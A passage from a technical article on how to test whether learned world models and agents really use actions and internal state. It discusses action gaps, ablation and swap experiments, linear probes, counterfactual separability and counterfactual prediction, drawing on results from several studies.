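where $D$ is the decoder and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. If the encoder gave the same vector for every observation, the decoder couldn't recover the action, so this term also discourages collapse. The full version decodes five actions from the change over five steps.

Delta-JEPA planned better than LeWorldModel on all four tasks. Its success rate was 100% on the two-room task, compared with 74.9% for LeWorldModel, and 79.3% on the cube task, compared with 64.1%. Very small and very large values of $\lambda$ both hurt planning on PushT.

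However, the loss can't determine an action's effect when the recordings don't. In the ball example, suppose the encoding is the ball's position. It changes by $-0.5z$ at every recorded step, which is exactly the push, so the decoder is perfect. The correct, indifferent and reversed predictors all fit the recorded positions, so all three have a total loss of zero. The second term acts on encodings of real observations and affects the predictor only by changing its targets.

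The paper also fixes 512 starting histories, changes the final action, and plots how far each prediction moves from the prediction for a zero action. Delta-JEPA's average responses to different actions are clearly separate, while LeWorldModel's lie close together near zero. But LeWorldModel's training fixes the overall scale of its encodings and Delta-JEPA's doesn't, so scale may account for part of the difference in response size.

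### Whether this training spoils the gap as a test

A gap is weaker evidence when training has rewarded it, and how much weaker depends on the reward. Suppose a loss requires only that the predictions for two pushes of the ball differ by some margin, much as ActSWM's penalty does for recorded and zero controls. The model that ignores pushes would fail this requirement, but the reversed model would meet it. The reversed model would also satisfy a loss like the one Kim, Lee and colleagues used, which requires the prediction for the recorded push to match the recorded outcome better than the prediction for another push does. After such training, a large output gap or error gap mainly confirms that the training worked.

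Training on executed alternatives, by contrast, gives the reversed model a large loss. For pushes of −1 and +1, the true difference between the outcomes is −2, but the reversed model predicts +2. If a model trained this way also predicts the right differences from new states, that is ordinary evidence that it generalises. But the restricted forks show that success with one kind of action pair is weak evidence of success with another.

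Delta-JEPA's loss can enlarge the gap by changing what the encoder represents. The action is easier to recover if the encoding emphasises whatever the action moves directly. On PushT, a linear probe recovered the pusher's position with an error of 0.004 from Delta-JEPA's encodings, compared with 0.017 from LeWorldModel's. For the block's position, the errors were 0.189 and 0.041 respectively. The output gap between such encodings could therefore grow because the pusher takes up more of the vector, even if the model is no better at predicting what the push does to the block. This trade-off isn't inevitable, as the block's position became easier to recover in the cube task.

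The response ratio removes some of this inflation because the encoder also enlarges the true gap in the denominator, but the ratio still gives more weight to the pusher. Measuring the predicted and true differences in physical units, separately for the pusher and the block, would avoid this weighting. Planning success is also a useful measure because none of these losses directly optimizes it.

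## Removing, swapping and reading out the state

Experimenters with access to a model's internals can change its state directly, without giving it a new history. For the agent at the closed door, they could delete its memory, replace it with the memory from an episode in which the agent never found the key, or edit only the record of the key. They could also train a probe, a classifier that takes the memory as input, to tell whether the agent has the key.

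Deleting, swapping and editing change the state while the observation and action stay fixed. A probe only reads the state. Each possible result has more than one explanation:

| Method | If the prediction changes, or the probe succeeds | If the prediction stays the same, or the probe fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the state | The prediction depends on the state, or the blank state disrupts the model | The prediction doesn't need the state, or the same information arrives by another route |
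| Swap in another episode's state | The prediction depends on something that differs between the two states | The prediction ignores the state, or the two states agree on everything relevant |
| Edit one fact | The prediction depends on that fact, or on something else the edit altered | The prediction ignores the fact, or the edit missed the copy that the model uses |
| Probe for a fact | The probe can recover the fact from the state | The state lacks the fact, or holds it in a form the probe can't read |

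### What replaces a deleted state

A network can't run with missing values, so deleting a vector means replacing its values with others. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, call this ablation. Zero ablation sets the values to zero, mean ablation replaces them with their average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces them with the vector's values on another input.

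Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Take two inputs that differ in a single fact, and let $a$ and $a'$ be the values of one internal signal for the actual input and for the other one. Replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the signal unchanged, −1 gives it the value for the opposite fact, and 0 puts it halfway between those two values.

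Suppose one number in the agent's memory is 3 when it has the key and 1 when it doesn't. If the agent has the key, setting this number to zero gives a dose of −2, well past the −1 for having no key. If the agent had the key in 90% of training episodes, the average is 2.8, and setting the number to that gives a dose of 0.8, close to the original 1. Zero ablation could therefore exaggerate how much the model relies on the key, while mean ablation could hide it.

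Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. As the dose to the most important neurons went from +1 to −1, the contributions of later components changed almost linearly. Beyond −1 they levelled off, so a dose past that point doesn't simply produce a stronger version of a normal change.

### States the model never met

Blanking a whole memory is a more drastic change. A recurrent vector of zeros may occur only at the start of an episode, so using one in front of the door gives the model a combination that did not occur in training. The model may then predict badly for reasons unrelated to the key. Subramanian's matched state perturbation has the same weakness.

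One check is to include predictions that don't depend on the deleted information. A model of a phone should still predict the clock app correctly without a record of where the file is. If it gets that wrong too, the deletion has damaged the model more generally.

Another check is to retrain the model without the state so that it can adapt. This shows whether a model can do the task without the state, but not what the original model used. If performance drops a lot when the state is blanked at test time but only a little after retraining, the blank state could have disrupted the original model, or the retrained model could have learned another way to do the task. If performance drops a lot in both cases, disruption is an unlikely explanation.

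### A phone agent that needs its predictor but predicts badly

In *GUI-JEPA*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on an agent that chooses actions on a phone. They removed a predictor instead of a memory, but the reasoning is the same. A frozen encoder turns the screenshot into vectors. The predictor then transforms these vectors once for each possible action, such as tapping a button or scrolling. A scoring component compares each result with the user's instruction.

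They tested the agent on recorded phone tasks, counting a step as correct if the agent chose the recorded action. These are averages over three training runs, for tasks similar to those in training and with a separate instruction for each step:

| Version | Steps correct |
|---|---|
| Complete agent | 82.8% |
| Predictor removed at test time | 61.0% |
| Retrained without the predictor | 62.3% |
| Predictor started from random weights, then trained in the same way | 82.6% |

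Removing the predictor cost about 22 percentage points. Retraining recovered little of this, so unfamiliar inputs explain little of the loss.

The predictor was inaccurate, which casts doubt on the natural conclusion that the agent chooses actions by predicting their results. Its output had an average cosine similarity of only 0.467 to the encoding of the real next screen, while copying the current encoding scored 0.788. The predicted change pointed in the right direction in 52.6% of steps, where chance is 50%.

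These results are compatible because the agent's final training rewards it for choosing the recorded action and has no term for predicting the next screen. The predictor had earlier been trained to predict screens, but it still did worse than copying, with a similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.793. Starting the predictor from random weights instead made almost no difference to the final agent and little difference to how strongly the predictor responded to the action. When the actions were shuffled, the output of the predictor that started from random weights had a similarity of 0.887 to the original, compared with 0.86 for the one first trained to predict screens.

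Removing the predictor lowered accuracy by 21.9 points, 19.0 of which came from scrolling, opening an app and going back. These actions apply to the whole screen, and the predictor's output is the scoring component's only information about which one it is scoring, so it can't tell them apart without the predictor. Accuracy on taps fell only from 83.9% to 83.2%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version without a predictor, in which the scoring component received the action directly. This version scored 82.4% and 82.0% in two training runs, close to the complete agent, but only 53.9% in a third. The agent therefore used the predictor mainly to pass information about the action to the scoring component, and this didn't require accurate predictions.

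### When other parts make up for a deletion

Deleting part of the state can also hide a predictor's reliance on it. Suppose an agent's memory records the key in two places, and the predictor uses the second record only if the first is blank. Deleting either record alone doesn't change the prediction, even though the predictor normally uses the first, so a deletion test reveals the reliance only if it removes both.

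Language models can partly compensate for a disabled component, which can make that component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, which moves information between words, another layer's effect increased to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied individual attention heads on a much wider range of text and found that this compensation was common but noisy and incomplete.

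Self-repair sounds like a backup system that switches on after damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts were active all along. In their account, a later component's contribution to the correct answer is

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose applied to the earlier component and $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants. If $\gamma$ is negative, the later component normally works against the earlier one. They call it a counterweight.

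Suppose the record of the key adds 1.0 to the model's score for "the door opens", and a later component subtracts 0.6 in response to the same record. Removing the record removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.4. The later component has only stopped subtracting, but this can look as if it repaired 60% of the damage.

In each of the four models, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the true-or-false answer. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably to a change in those neurons; 52 counteracted the change and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses also predicted the responses at two doses between them, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after a large loss would be unlikely to produce this pattern. However, the researchers chose components linked to words for truth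 and falsity, so counteracting components may be less common elsewhere.

When a world model compensates through a counterweight, the fall of 0.4 correctly measures how much the whole prediction depends on the record, and is misleading only as a measure of what one component contributes. When it compensates through a spare copy, the measured effect can be zero even though the model normally reads the deleted record.

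A memory can also help an agent mainly during training. In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that retrieves written lessons from earlier episodes, then adapts each lesson to the current situation or rejects it. The agent completed 85.2% of simulated household tasks with its memory and 83.0% when they switched the memory off after training. An agent trained without any memory completed only 76.4%. Their explanation is that learning to adapt old lessons improved the agent's own reasoning. Removing the memory after training therefore measures only how much the trained agent still depends on it.

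### Why a swap can reveal more than a deletion

Activation patching copies internal signals from one run of a model into another. The copied values are realistic because the model produced them, but they may be unrealistic in combination with the new observation.

A swap also gives the experimenter a specific result to look for. If an agent with the key receives the memory of an agent without it, a model that uses its memory correctly should predict that pushing the door leaves it closed. After a deletion, accuracy may fall in general, without any particular prediction being the right one. But swapping the whole memory changes many facts at once, so the two episodes should match in everything except the key.

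*MemHarness* shows how deletion and swapping can disagree. Each stored lesson comes with a description of the situation in which the agent learned it. Wu and colleagues deleted this description in one test and replaced it with the description from a random lesson in another:

| Description of the old situation | Household: lessons rejected | Household: tasks solved | Shopping: lessons rejected | Shopping: tasks solved |
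|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.7% | 85.2% | 56.0% | 75.6% |
| Deleted | 7.8% | 80.0% | 55.9% | 73.0% |
| From a random lesson | 13.3% | 84.3% | 63.3% | 73.6% |

The swap shows that the agent responds to a mismatch, although the rejection rates after deletion alone would suggest that it ignores the description. Success on household tasks falls more after deletion than after the swap, the opposite of the ranking by rejection rate. This may be because rejecting a lesson does little harm, whereas an agent without the description may follow unsuitable lessons.

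### Following the decisive field

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) combines deletions and swaps with a control for overreaction. The language model reads a written situation and must choose from a short list of action codes. The decisive information is a reason for one option, an earlier commitment, or a veto, depending on the case. The experimenter fixes the correct action in advance. This tests choices of action, but the same design would work for predictions.

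A model could pass a test of responsiveness by changing its action whenever anything in the prompt changed. The score therefore subtracts its responses to an irrelevant cue:

$$B = P(\text{correct action} \mid \text{relevant change}) - P(\text{changed action} \mid \text{irrelevant cue})$$

The main benchmark has 57,816 scored responses. The full agent changed its action after an irrelevant cue in only 0.8% of cases. These are the average scores with and without two of its components:

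| Agent | Responds to reasons | Responds to vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.973 | 0.989 |
| Without the reason component | −0.044 | 0.954 |
| Without the veto component | 0.977 | −0.008 |

Each removal eliminated the matching response and left the other almost intact, which general disruption would be unlikely to do. But the prompt also included a rule about the removed component, so the model may have been following that rule.

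Jia then ran other controls on four open-weight models. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Control | Loss |
|---|---|
| Remove the state fields | 55.0 |
| Choose actions at their usual frequencies, without the decisive information | 59.3 |
| Use the decisive information from a different event | 89.5 |
| Ordinary deletion of the decisive field | 4.1 |
| Stricter deletion of the decisive field, largest model only | 96.1 |

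The swap reduced accuracy more than removing the fields did, because a model that follows wrong information will usually be wrong, while a model without the information can still guess correctly. The two deletions of the decisive field show that an incomplete removal can be misleading. The ordinary version probably left much of the information elsewhere in the prompt. The stricter version removed it more completely, and the largest model's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 3.7%. That is far worse than random guessing, so the model probably fell back on a default action.

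A smaller experiment tested whether the decisive field was sufficient by itself. Two models each gave 120 responses under six conditions:

| Prompt contains | gpt-5.4-mini | qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | 100% | 100% |
| Full state and a misleading irrelevant cue | 100% | 100% |
| Decisive field only | 100% | 100% |
| An action prior only | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Surrounding details only | 3.3% | 3.3% |
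| Decisive field from another event | 0.8% | 1.7% |

The two models have almost identical results in the last row, but they failed differently. The first followed the wrong field in 95.8% of cases, while the second did so in only 53.3% and mostly chose another wrong action in the rest. To see this difference, the experimenter has to record which action the model chose, not just whether that action was correct.

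The perfect scores are much weaker evidence than they appear because, in all 240 responses with only the decisive field, that field contained the code of the correct action. In one example, the model is told that the evidence selects action B, so choosing B is close to following an instruction. Jia acknowledges that the test involves no hidden reasoning. The full requests in StateAliasBench had a similar problem because they described the next screen. In the door example, a better field would record that the key is in the bag and leave the model to work out what a push will do.

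Jia also tested the method on a more realistic task, in which six models had to find the files responsible for 300 real software problems. Here the decisive field came from the problem report and the project's files, not from the known answer. Adding the binding score to a statistical forecast of success raised its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, from 0.873 to 0.935. But a response counted as a success only if it avoided several errors, including following a scrambled state. The score and the outcome may therefore partly measure the same thing, which would account for some of the improvement.

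### Editing one fact

Editing a state can show which part of it matters. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues edited the internal signals of a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves, without the rules or any view of the board. They first trained probes to detect the contents of each square from those signals. They then adjusted the signals until a probe detected a disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the edited board.

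This worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play, so unfamiliar states don't always invalidate an experiment. The result is strong evidence that the network used its record of the board to predict moves, because random damage would be very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves for a new board.

An edit may have no effect because it changed a copy of the information that the predictor doesn't use. Suppose a state contains two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are both +1 when the agent has the key and −1 when it doesn't. The predictor uses $x_1$, but a probe trained on the state relies on $x_2$. Changing $x_2$ from +1 to −1 reverses the probe's output but doesn't change the prediction. This doesn't show that the model ignores information about the key, because the prediction still depends on $x_1$.

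Written states are easier to edit, but the facts in them are often related. Suppose a state says "the agent picked up the key" and "the key is in the bag". If the experimenter deletes only the second fact, the model might infer from the first that the agent still has the key and make the same prediction as before. The experimenter should change the related facts too, and separately edit an irrelevant fact as a control.

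*MemHarness* instead keeps the memory fixed and edits the current observation so that the memory no longer applies. In one case, an agent looking for a mug has advice in its memory to search the countertops if the drawers are empty. The original observation shows an empty drawer, and the edit puts a mug in it. Another edit raises the price of a shirt above the buyer's limit, so the advice to buy once everything matches no longer applies.

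Wu and colleagues used a language model to make 1,000 such edits in each environment. The rejection rate rose from 0.6% to 6.4% in the household tasks and from 72.1% to 78.8% in the shopping tasks. In the edited household cases, the agent rewrote the lesson 56.3% of the time and left it unchanged 37.3% of the time. If the edits worked as intended, the agent often kept advice that no longer applied. The study tested only how the agent revised the lesson, not whether it then acted correctly. Making equally small edits that leave the memory applicable would show how much of the response comes from the mismatch.

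### Why a readable fact may not be a used fact

One of the phone models in the first section correctly recorded where the file was but never used that record. A probe would still have read the location, because it is trained to find a fact anywhere in the state.

A flexible probe can also compute a fact that the model never computed. If the state stores every past screen, a large enough probe can learn to find the last time someone moved a file and infer where it is now, even if the world model never does. The probe's success shows only that the state contains enough information to locate the file.

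A failed probe is ambiguous too, because the information may be present in a simple form that doesn't match the probe's labels. In the original Othello study, simple linear probes did poorly at telling black discs from white ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes worked well when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move.

A recent informal experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, shows how hard probe errors can be to interpret. The model read about 4,000 simulated transcripts of an agent using a website. The website locks the account permanently after three failed logins, and logging out resets the count. The transcripts never state whether the account is locked, and the third failure produces the same message as the first two.

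A linear probe identified which of six states the session was in 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that used only the words in the transcript. In cases where the state depended on the order of events, the probe scored 80.8%. No method that ignored order could have scored more than 60.4% in those cases, so the model's signals contained more than a count of events.

But the probe could not reliably distinguish two failed logins from a locked account. In cases that depended on the order of events, it chose correctly between the two only 50.8% of the time, yet its confidence in its wrong answers was 79 to 93%. The model might have stored the wrong count, or no count that the probe could read. To find out which, the researchers trained two new probes on different halves of the data. If the model had stored a wrong count, both probes should have given the same wrong answer.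 They agreed on only 34% of the original probe's errors, so their answers were probably guesses.

The probe's accuracy also varied with the number of irrelevant events since the last failed login. Immediately after a failed login, it correctly identified 82% of the sessions with two failures and 59% of the locked ones. After a longer run of irrelevant events, it correctly identified 10% and 96%, respectively. The probe may have been tracking elapsed time rather than the number of failed logins.

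None of this shows that the model would make the wrong prediction. It can count the failures in the transcript when it needs to, without keeping a running total. The experiment only had the model read the transcripts. A direct test would have it predict the result of entering the correct password, which works after two failures but not once the account is locked.

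## What a large gap does and does not show about knowledge

A large action gap, well above the noise, shows that a model's prediction depends on the action. To conclude that the model has learned what actions do, we also have to assume that its predictions differ in the right direction and by the right amount, that they do so in the situations where the action matters, and that all of this holds for actions missing from the training data. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the gap is large.

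### Direction and size

In the door example, Model D had the same average action gap as the correct model, although it got the key's effect backwards. Subramanian acknowledges that a model's response to the action may be in the wrong direction, and suggests two further tests. One compares the direction of the predicted difference with that of the true difference. The other checks whether the model ranks the recorded future above alternative futures.

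*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* gives direction and size separate numbers. The researchers restore a simulator to the same state, execute several actions and subtract the average outcome from each outcome. They do the same with the model's predictions. If $R$ contains all the true deviations and $\hat R$ all the predicted ones, then

$$g = \frac{\lVert \hat R\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert}, \qquad c = \frac{\hat R \cdot R}{\lVert \hat R\rVert\,\lVert R\rVert}, \qquad \frac{\lVert \hat R - R\rVert^2}{\lVert R\rVert^2} = 1 + g^2 - 2gc$$

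Here $g$ is the relative size of the response and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true responses. With two actions, $g^2$ is the response ratio, and the last quantity is the square of the directional error that Gaggar and colleagues proposed.

A model that ignores the action has $g = 0$ and an error of 1. A model that responds to the action has a lower error than this only if $g$ is less than $2c$. For example, a model whose response has exactly the right size ($g = 1$) but a cosine of only $c = 0.4$ has an error of 1.2. It would predict the differences between actions more accurately if it ignored the action.

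The formula also suggests one reason training can produce small gaps. For a fixed positive $c$, the error is lowest when $g = c$. Shrinking the response in the example to 0.4 of the correct size lowers the error from 1.2 to 0.84. Ordinary squared-error training therefore favors a weak response when the direction is uncertain, and a penalty that forces the gap to be large could make the predictions worse.

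A response in the right direction can still mislead a planner if its size is wrong. Suppose the ball is at 0, the target is at 1, and the planner can push the ball by 0.5 or 1. A model that doubles every effect predicts that the smaller push will reach the target, so the planner leaves the ball halfway there.

### Ranking the true outcomes

Since a planner chooses between actions, an experimenter can also test whether the model ranks them correctly. Low prediction error doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. In an example based on a construction in *Dual-Frontier* (2026), one action reaches the goal with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.49, but the model predicts 0.50 and 0.51. The largest error is 0.02, yet the model ranks the worse action higher. The construction works for any error above zero. The paper also describes a model that is completely wrong about one transition but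 still ranks every action correctly, because that transition never affects the reward.

*MA-WAM* (2026) directly tested how well a world model for several agents acting together ranks candidate actions in five settings. The agents' policy proposed eight candidates from each restored simulator state. The model ordered 58 to 74% of pairs correctly, depending on the setting, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions therefore carry some information about which candidates are better, but it often misranks the options its planner has to choose from.

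A wrong ranking can come from the distance measure as well as from the predictor. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* tests LeWorldModel with 300 action sequences from each of 64 starting states per task. The researchers rank the sequences by how close their predicted encodings are to the encoded goal, and then again using the encodings of the true outcomes. They compare both rankings with physical distances from the goal. On an arm-reaching task, the rank correlation was 0.464 with predicted outcomes and 0.975 with true ones, so prediction errors caused most of the misranking. On PushT, the figures were 0.193 and 0.631. On the cube task, both were near zero. Even perfect predictions would not have helped there, because distance in the encoded space was almost unrelated to the cube's distance from its goal.

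The same paper tests whether errors in the action gap matter more than errors common to every action. Chen and colleagues argue that content shared by all candidate actions can't change their ranking. That holds if the planner's score is linear in the prediction. If the score is squared distance to a goal, a shared error can change the ranking when it has a component along the difference between two candidates' predictions.

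In 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, the shared error made up more of the squared error than the action-dependent error did. In six of those 14, replacing only the action-dependent part of each prediction with the truth still gave better rankings and better top candidates than replacing only the shared part. Replacing only the shared part was not clearly better in any of the 16. But in a separate study of LeWorldModel that executed the chosen actions, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks. An accurate action gap can therefore matter more than the action-dependent share of the error suggests, though not in every setting.

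It is harder to get better plans by training a model to improve the gap. Across 72 training runs, some training objectives improved the measures of response, but the researchers could not confirm that these models planned better than models trained for just as long with the ordinary loss.

### The right situations

An average gap can be exactly right even when the gap in every situation is wrong. This happens at the door with Model A, which does not use its memory.

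The measure that Gaggar and colleagues use can expose this. It in effect divides the total error by the total true effect. Model A predicts an effect of 0.45 in both states, but the true effects are 0.9 and 0, so its score is $(0.45 + 0.45)/(0.9 + 0) = 1$, the same as for a model that ignores the action. Model D scores 2. The measure also counts false effects in states where the action does nothing, which dividing case by case can't do.

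A single average over a test set could also hide regions where the model responds weakly, like those in *AnyGoal*, especially if the test recordings come from the same expert as the training data.

### Actions that nobody tried

Gaggar and colleagues also tested how training data affect a model's predictions for unfamiliar actions. They retrained only the part of TD-MPC2, a published world model for control, that predicts the next state, using 100,000 recorded steps for each version. One version learned from successful expert demonstrations, another from demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, and a third from an even sweep of the workspace.

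They then made small changes to the actions in 50 fixed trajectories for each of two tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg. The expert and noisy-expert versions predicted states about equally well, but the noisy version was better at predicting the effects of changed actions, by about 16% on the cube task and 48% on the peg task. The sweep gave the worst results on both measures, probably because it spread the data too thinly. A varied set of actions is therefore not enough if the recordings contain few of the states that matter.

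A model can respond to actions without predicting their effects well. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) tests models that predict which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. The models responded to new trajectories for the car, but their accuracy fell as those trajectories became less like the ones in training. The paper reports both accuracy with the correct trajectory and the drop in accuracy when another trajectory replaces it. ReCast had the highest accuracy and the largest drop among the learned models. Together, these results are better evidence that it uses the trajectory to predict accurately than either result alone.

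### Counterfactual separability

Gaps can still be useful, and some evidence links them to successful planning. Zhou and Zhang propose counterfactual separability (CFS), a measure of whether a model's predictions are far apart when the true outcomes differ and close together when they don't.

The experimenter takes many pairs of action sequences, each pair starting from the same history. The simulator labels each pair by whether the two sequences lead to different outcomes, such as different rooms in a maze. The model predicts the encoded future for both sequences, and the experimenter measures the distance $d$ between the predictions. CFS is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, for telling the two kinds of pair apart by distance:

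$$\text{CFS} = P\big(d_{\text{different outcomes}} > d_{\text{same outcome}}\big)$$

CFS is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with different outcomes has a larger distance than a randomly chosen pair with the same outcome, with ties counting as half. Suppose three pairs with different outcomes have distances of 5, 3 and 1, and two pairs with the same outcome have distances of 2 and 0.5. The pair with different outcomes has the larger distance in five of the six comparisons, so CFS is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

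Multiplying all the encodings by ten doesn't change CFS, and responding strongly to every change of action doesn't raise a model's score. CFS can also detect missing memory. At the door, pushing and waiting lead to different outcomes only with the key. Model A's two predictions are equally far apart with and without the key, so its CFS for these pairs is 0.5, compared with 1 for the correct model and 0 for Model D.

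CFS doesn't measure whether the model predicts the right outcome for each action. A model that reverses every push of the ball keeps all the distances the same, so it scores as well as the correct model.

Zhou and Zhang also trained their own recurrent model, CLWM, with the same kind of outcome labels. It predicts futures for 64 action sequences from each starting history. A contrastive loss pulls together predicted futures with the same outcome and pushes apart those with different outcomes. The loss concentrates on hard cases, such as futures that look alike but leave a hidden object in different places.

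They compared it with five other models on their tabletop and maze tasks, called Occluded Push and Aliased Maze. The figures are averages over five training seeds:

| Model | Push: success | Push: CFS | Maze: success | Maze: CFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained to reconstruct images | 47.8% | 0.61 | 52.4% | 0.58 |
| Recurrent, also trained on rewards | 55.6% | 0.66 | 58.1% | 0.63 |
| Recurrent, with an ordinary contrastive loss | 58.4% | 0.70 | 61.5% | 0.68 |
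| Dreamer-style | 62.9% | 0.69 | 65.7% | 0.67 |
| TD-MPC-style | 65.1% | 0.71 | 67.3% | 0.70 |
| CLWM | 74.6% | 0.84 | 78.9% | 0.86 |

In a third task, Deferred Kitchen, early actions decide whether later jobs are possible. CLWM achieved a normalised return of 72.3, compared with 62.8 for the best of the other models. The share of failures in which the planner chose a sequence with a high predicted value but a low real value fell from 18.4% to 9.7%.

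### How strong the link to planning is

Across the five models other than CLWM, CFS correlated with success at 0.94 on Occluded Push and 0.95 on Aliased Maze. Zhou and Zhang exclude CLWM because its training directly encourages a high CFS.

The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.94 from only five independent points runs from about 0.34 to almost 1. Leaving out the weakest model lowers the two correlations to about 0.78 and 0.84. The second task isn't an independent confirmation, because it uses the same five kinds of model. The Dreamer-style model also beat the one with the ordinary contrastive loss on both tasks, despite a slightly lower CFS. These results suggest that CFS is worth measuring, but not that it is reliable for choosing between two similar models.

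The comparison with CLWM has a different weakness because only CLWM receives outcome labels from the simulator during training. For Occluded Push, the label is the hidden object's position relative to the goal, which is very close to the information the planner needs. Part of CLWM's advantage may therefore come from the labels. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they neither gave the same labels to another model nor trained CLWM to predict outcomes without the contrastive loss.

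The ablations provide some evidence that the choice of comparisons also matters. A version with randomly chosen contrasting cases succeeded in 68.1% of pushing trials and 70.6% of maze trials. Choosing hard cases raised these rates to 74.6% and 78.9%. Both versions used the same labels, so access to labels can't explain the difference.

It is less clear that CLWM's advantage comes from handling hidden facts better. When the researchers made the maze's corridors even more alike, CLWM's lead over the TD-MPC-style model stayed at about 11 percentage points. If CLWM were mainly better at telling lookalike places apart, we might expect its lead to grow.

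### Recovering the action from the prediction

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, connect action use to planning in another way. They train a probe to recover the action from the encodings before and after it. If actions have distinct effects on the encoding, the probe should succeed.

The "after" encoding can come from the real next observation or from the model's prediction. They train one probe on each kind of transition and test both probes on both kinds, which gives the four errors of the Action-Consistency Transfer Matrix:

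| | Tested on real transitions | Tested on predicted transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real transitions | $D_{TT}$ | $D_{TP}$ |
| Trained on predicted transitions | $D_{PT}$ | $D_{PP}$ |

A low $D_{PP}$ alone is weak evidence because the predictor receives the action as an input. It could copy the action into an unused part of its output. The output gap would then be large and a probe could easily recover the action, even though the prediction contained nothing about the action's effects. The predictor in the phone agent GUI-JEPA did something similar. Its output showed which action it had received, but it predicted the next screen badly. In such a case, a probe trained on predictions should fail on real transitions, making $D_{PT}$ much larger than $D_{PP}$.

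To see whether the difference matters, the researchers trained versions of LeWorldModel with an extra loss for recovering the action from real transitions, from predicted ones, or from both. These are the results for the cube task, with errors multiplied by 100:

| Extra loss | $D_{TT}$ | $D_{PP}$ | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.65 | 37 | 74% |
| Real transitions | 15.87 | 15 | 84% |
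| Predicted transitions | 33.77 | 11 | 78% |
| Both | 15.40 | 9 | 84% |

Making actions easier to recover from the predictions helped less than making them easier to recover from real transitions, except on the simpler tasks. In the two-room maze, training on predicted transitions gave 94% success and training on real ones gave 92%. On PushT, both gave 100%.

Among many versions of the model on the cube task, planning success had a rank correlation of 0.81 with low $D_{TT}$ and 0.50 with low prediction error. Adding the mismatch between $D_{TT}$ and $D_{TP}$ raised the correlation only from 0.81 to 0.82. $D_{TT}$ therefore accounts for most of the link to planning, and it doesn't involve the predictor. It measures whether the encoder preserves the effects of actions, so a model could score well on it while predicting those effects incorrectly.

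A score that combined the two quantities identified the better planner in 98.8% of pairs of trained models whose success rates differed by more than five percentage points. But the researchers had fitted the score's one adjustable weight on the same task. When they used that weight to compare LeWorldModel versions with DINO-WM models, the score ranked only 68.5% of pairs correctly.

### What would have happened in the same episode

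A model that perfectly predicts the effects of every action may still be unable to determine what would have happened in a particular episode under a different action. Suppose a boat heads east and an unseen current carries it off course. An interventional prediction of where a boat in this situation would end up if it headed north averages over all the currents it might meet. A strict counterfactual is about where this particular boat would have ended up if it had headed north in the current it did meet.

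Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, give a short proof that data about individual actions can't settle the second question. Let $U$ be a hidden disturbance drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and compare two possible worlds:

| | Outcome of $a$ | Outcome of $a'$ | If $a$ gave 1.5, $a'$ would have given |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | $U$ | $U$ | 1.5 |
| World 2 | $U$ | $-U$ | −1.5 |

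Flipping the sign of $U$ doesn't change how often each value occurs, so a perfect model makes identical predictions for both worlds, as in the earlier example with $U$ and $1 - U$. Its average action gap is correctly zero in both. But switching actions leaves the outcome unchanged in World 1 and changes it by $-2U$ in World 2.

This matters for decisions that must avoid harm. Suppose higher outcomes are better, and switching from $a$ to $a'$ counts as harmful if it lowers the outcome by more than 1. The probability of harm is 0 in World 1 and 31% in World 2. If a planner samples the two outcomes independently from a perfect model, it calculates a 24% probability of harm in both worlds.

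Sampling both predictions with the same random noise helps measure the average gap precisely, but it doesn't establish what the other action would have done in an individual episode. The model's noise need not correspond to the same real disturbance under each action. *Counterfactual World Models* proves this for a broad class of generative models. Relabelling the noise separately for each action leaves the distribution of predictions for every action unchanged, but may change the answer about the individual episode. More data or a bigger network can't determine which labelling is right, because the recordings never include two actions under the same disturbance.

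Some further assumption has to connect the actions. Yang and colleagues propose using what happened to infer the physical situation, including masses, friction and random disturbances, and then running every alternative action in that same situation. They also propose a planner that limits the probability of harm. The paper describes how to test these ideas but reports no results.

### Using the outcome to correct the prediction

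When the action and the disturbance have separate effects, the estimate from *Counterfactual World Models* is a much simpler method. It adds the predicted difference between two actions to the observed outcome. Suppose the model predicted that heading east would take the boat to (10, 0), but the boat reached (10, 3). The current evidently carried it 3 units north. If the model predicts (0, 10) for heading north, the corrected answer is (0, 13). Errors common to both predictions cancel, so only the predicted difference between the actions has to be right.

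With perfect predictions, the squared error that remains is the variance of the action's effect across disturbances. Dividing it by the error of the best prediction that ignores the observed outcome gives

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(Y(a') - Y(a)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}\big(Y(a')\big)}$$

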